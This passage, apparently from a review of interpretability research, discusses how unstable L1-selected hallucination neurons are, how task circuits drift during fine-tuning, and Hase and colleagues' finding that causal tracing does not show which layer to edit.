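But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier didn't use. As in network slimming, a small difference can decide which of several similar neurons an L1 penalty keeps. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, two selections shared on average 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either. With an L2 penalty, which spreads the weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked at the top.

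The evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations is weak. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. If the neurons produced false answers, removing them should have raised accuracy. Removing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect, but their test compares the altered model with the original, not with the model after random removals.

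The selected neurons predict hallucinations well without showing where in the model the relevant information is located. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions, yet a classifier trained on trivia still separated correct from hallucinated biomedical answers 87% of the time. The information is probably spread over many correlated neurons, so different small samples of them work about equally well.

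### Localisation after further training

Some methods find the parts of a model that a task uses and then train only those parts. This assumes that the task will keep depending on the same parts during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by tracing each task's circuit repeatedly during fine-tuning. They treated each whole weight matrix as one unit.

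The circuits changed substantially, even for tasks the model could already do well. Connections in the attention layers shifted more than those in the feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues then trained only the 800 parts they had located before fine-tuning. On arithmetic, this worked better than training the whole model but not much better than training 800 parts chosen at random, so most of the benefit seems to have come from training fewer parts.

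Located parts had a small advantage over random parts when the aim was to remove biological knowledge, which Chen and colleagues link to the feed-forward layers. With located parts, the model answered 73.6% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6% with random parts, and it kept slightly more of its other knowledge.

Chen and colleagues argue that the original locations had gone out of date. They located the circuit after ordinary fine-tuning, then returned to the original model and trained only those parts, which gave clearly better results on arithmetic. This suggests that it matters when the circuit is located, though the method isn't practical because it requires doing the training first.

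Some neurons do keep their roles. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that critical neurons stayed in the same positions after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the hallucination neurons they identified could already predict hallucinations in the base model, before instruction tuning. Neurons that support all of a model's output may be less likely to change roles than those used for one skill. A feed-forward matrix can stay important even if some of its neurons change roles, so its continued importance is not evidence that individual neurons kept theirs.

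### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Locating a behaviour may not help researchers change it, even if the location is correct and up to date. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input and then restores the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings back the right answer. Researchers had used it to choose which feed-forward layers to edit to replace a fact. Hase and colleagues found that the results did not indicate which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked in layers where causal tracing did not place the fact.

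They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing facts and strengthening them. For one kind, the tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better.

One reason may be that an edit can work without changing the original mechanism. A later layer can override what an earlier one contributes, just as the remaining weights in Optimal Brain Surgeon can make up for a deleted one. Whether an edit succeeds is therefore poor evidence of whether the fact was stored in the edited layer.

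Hase and colleagues compared layers, not neurons, and causal tracing restores activations, whereas pruning removes them. A deletion test directly measures what happens without the selected neurons, so their result doesn't contradict it. But their result does mean that the neurons whose removal stops a model from outputting a fact may not be the best ones to edit in order to replace that fact.
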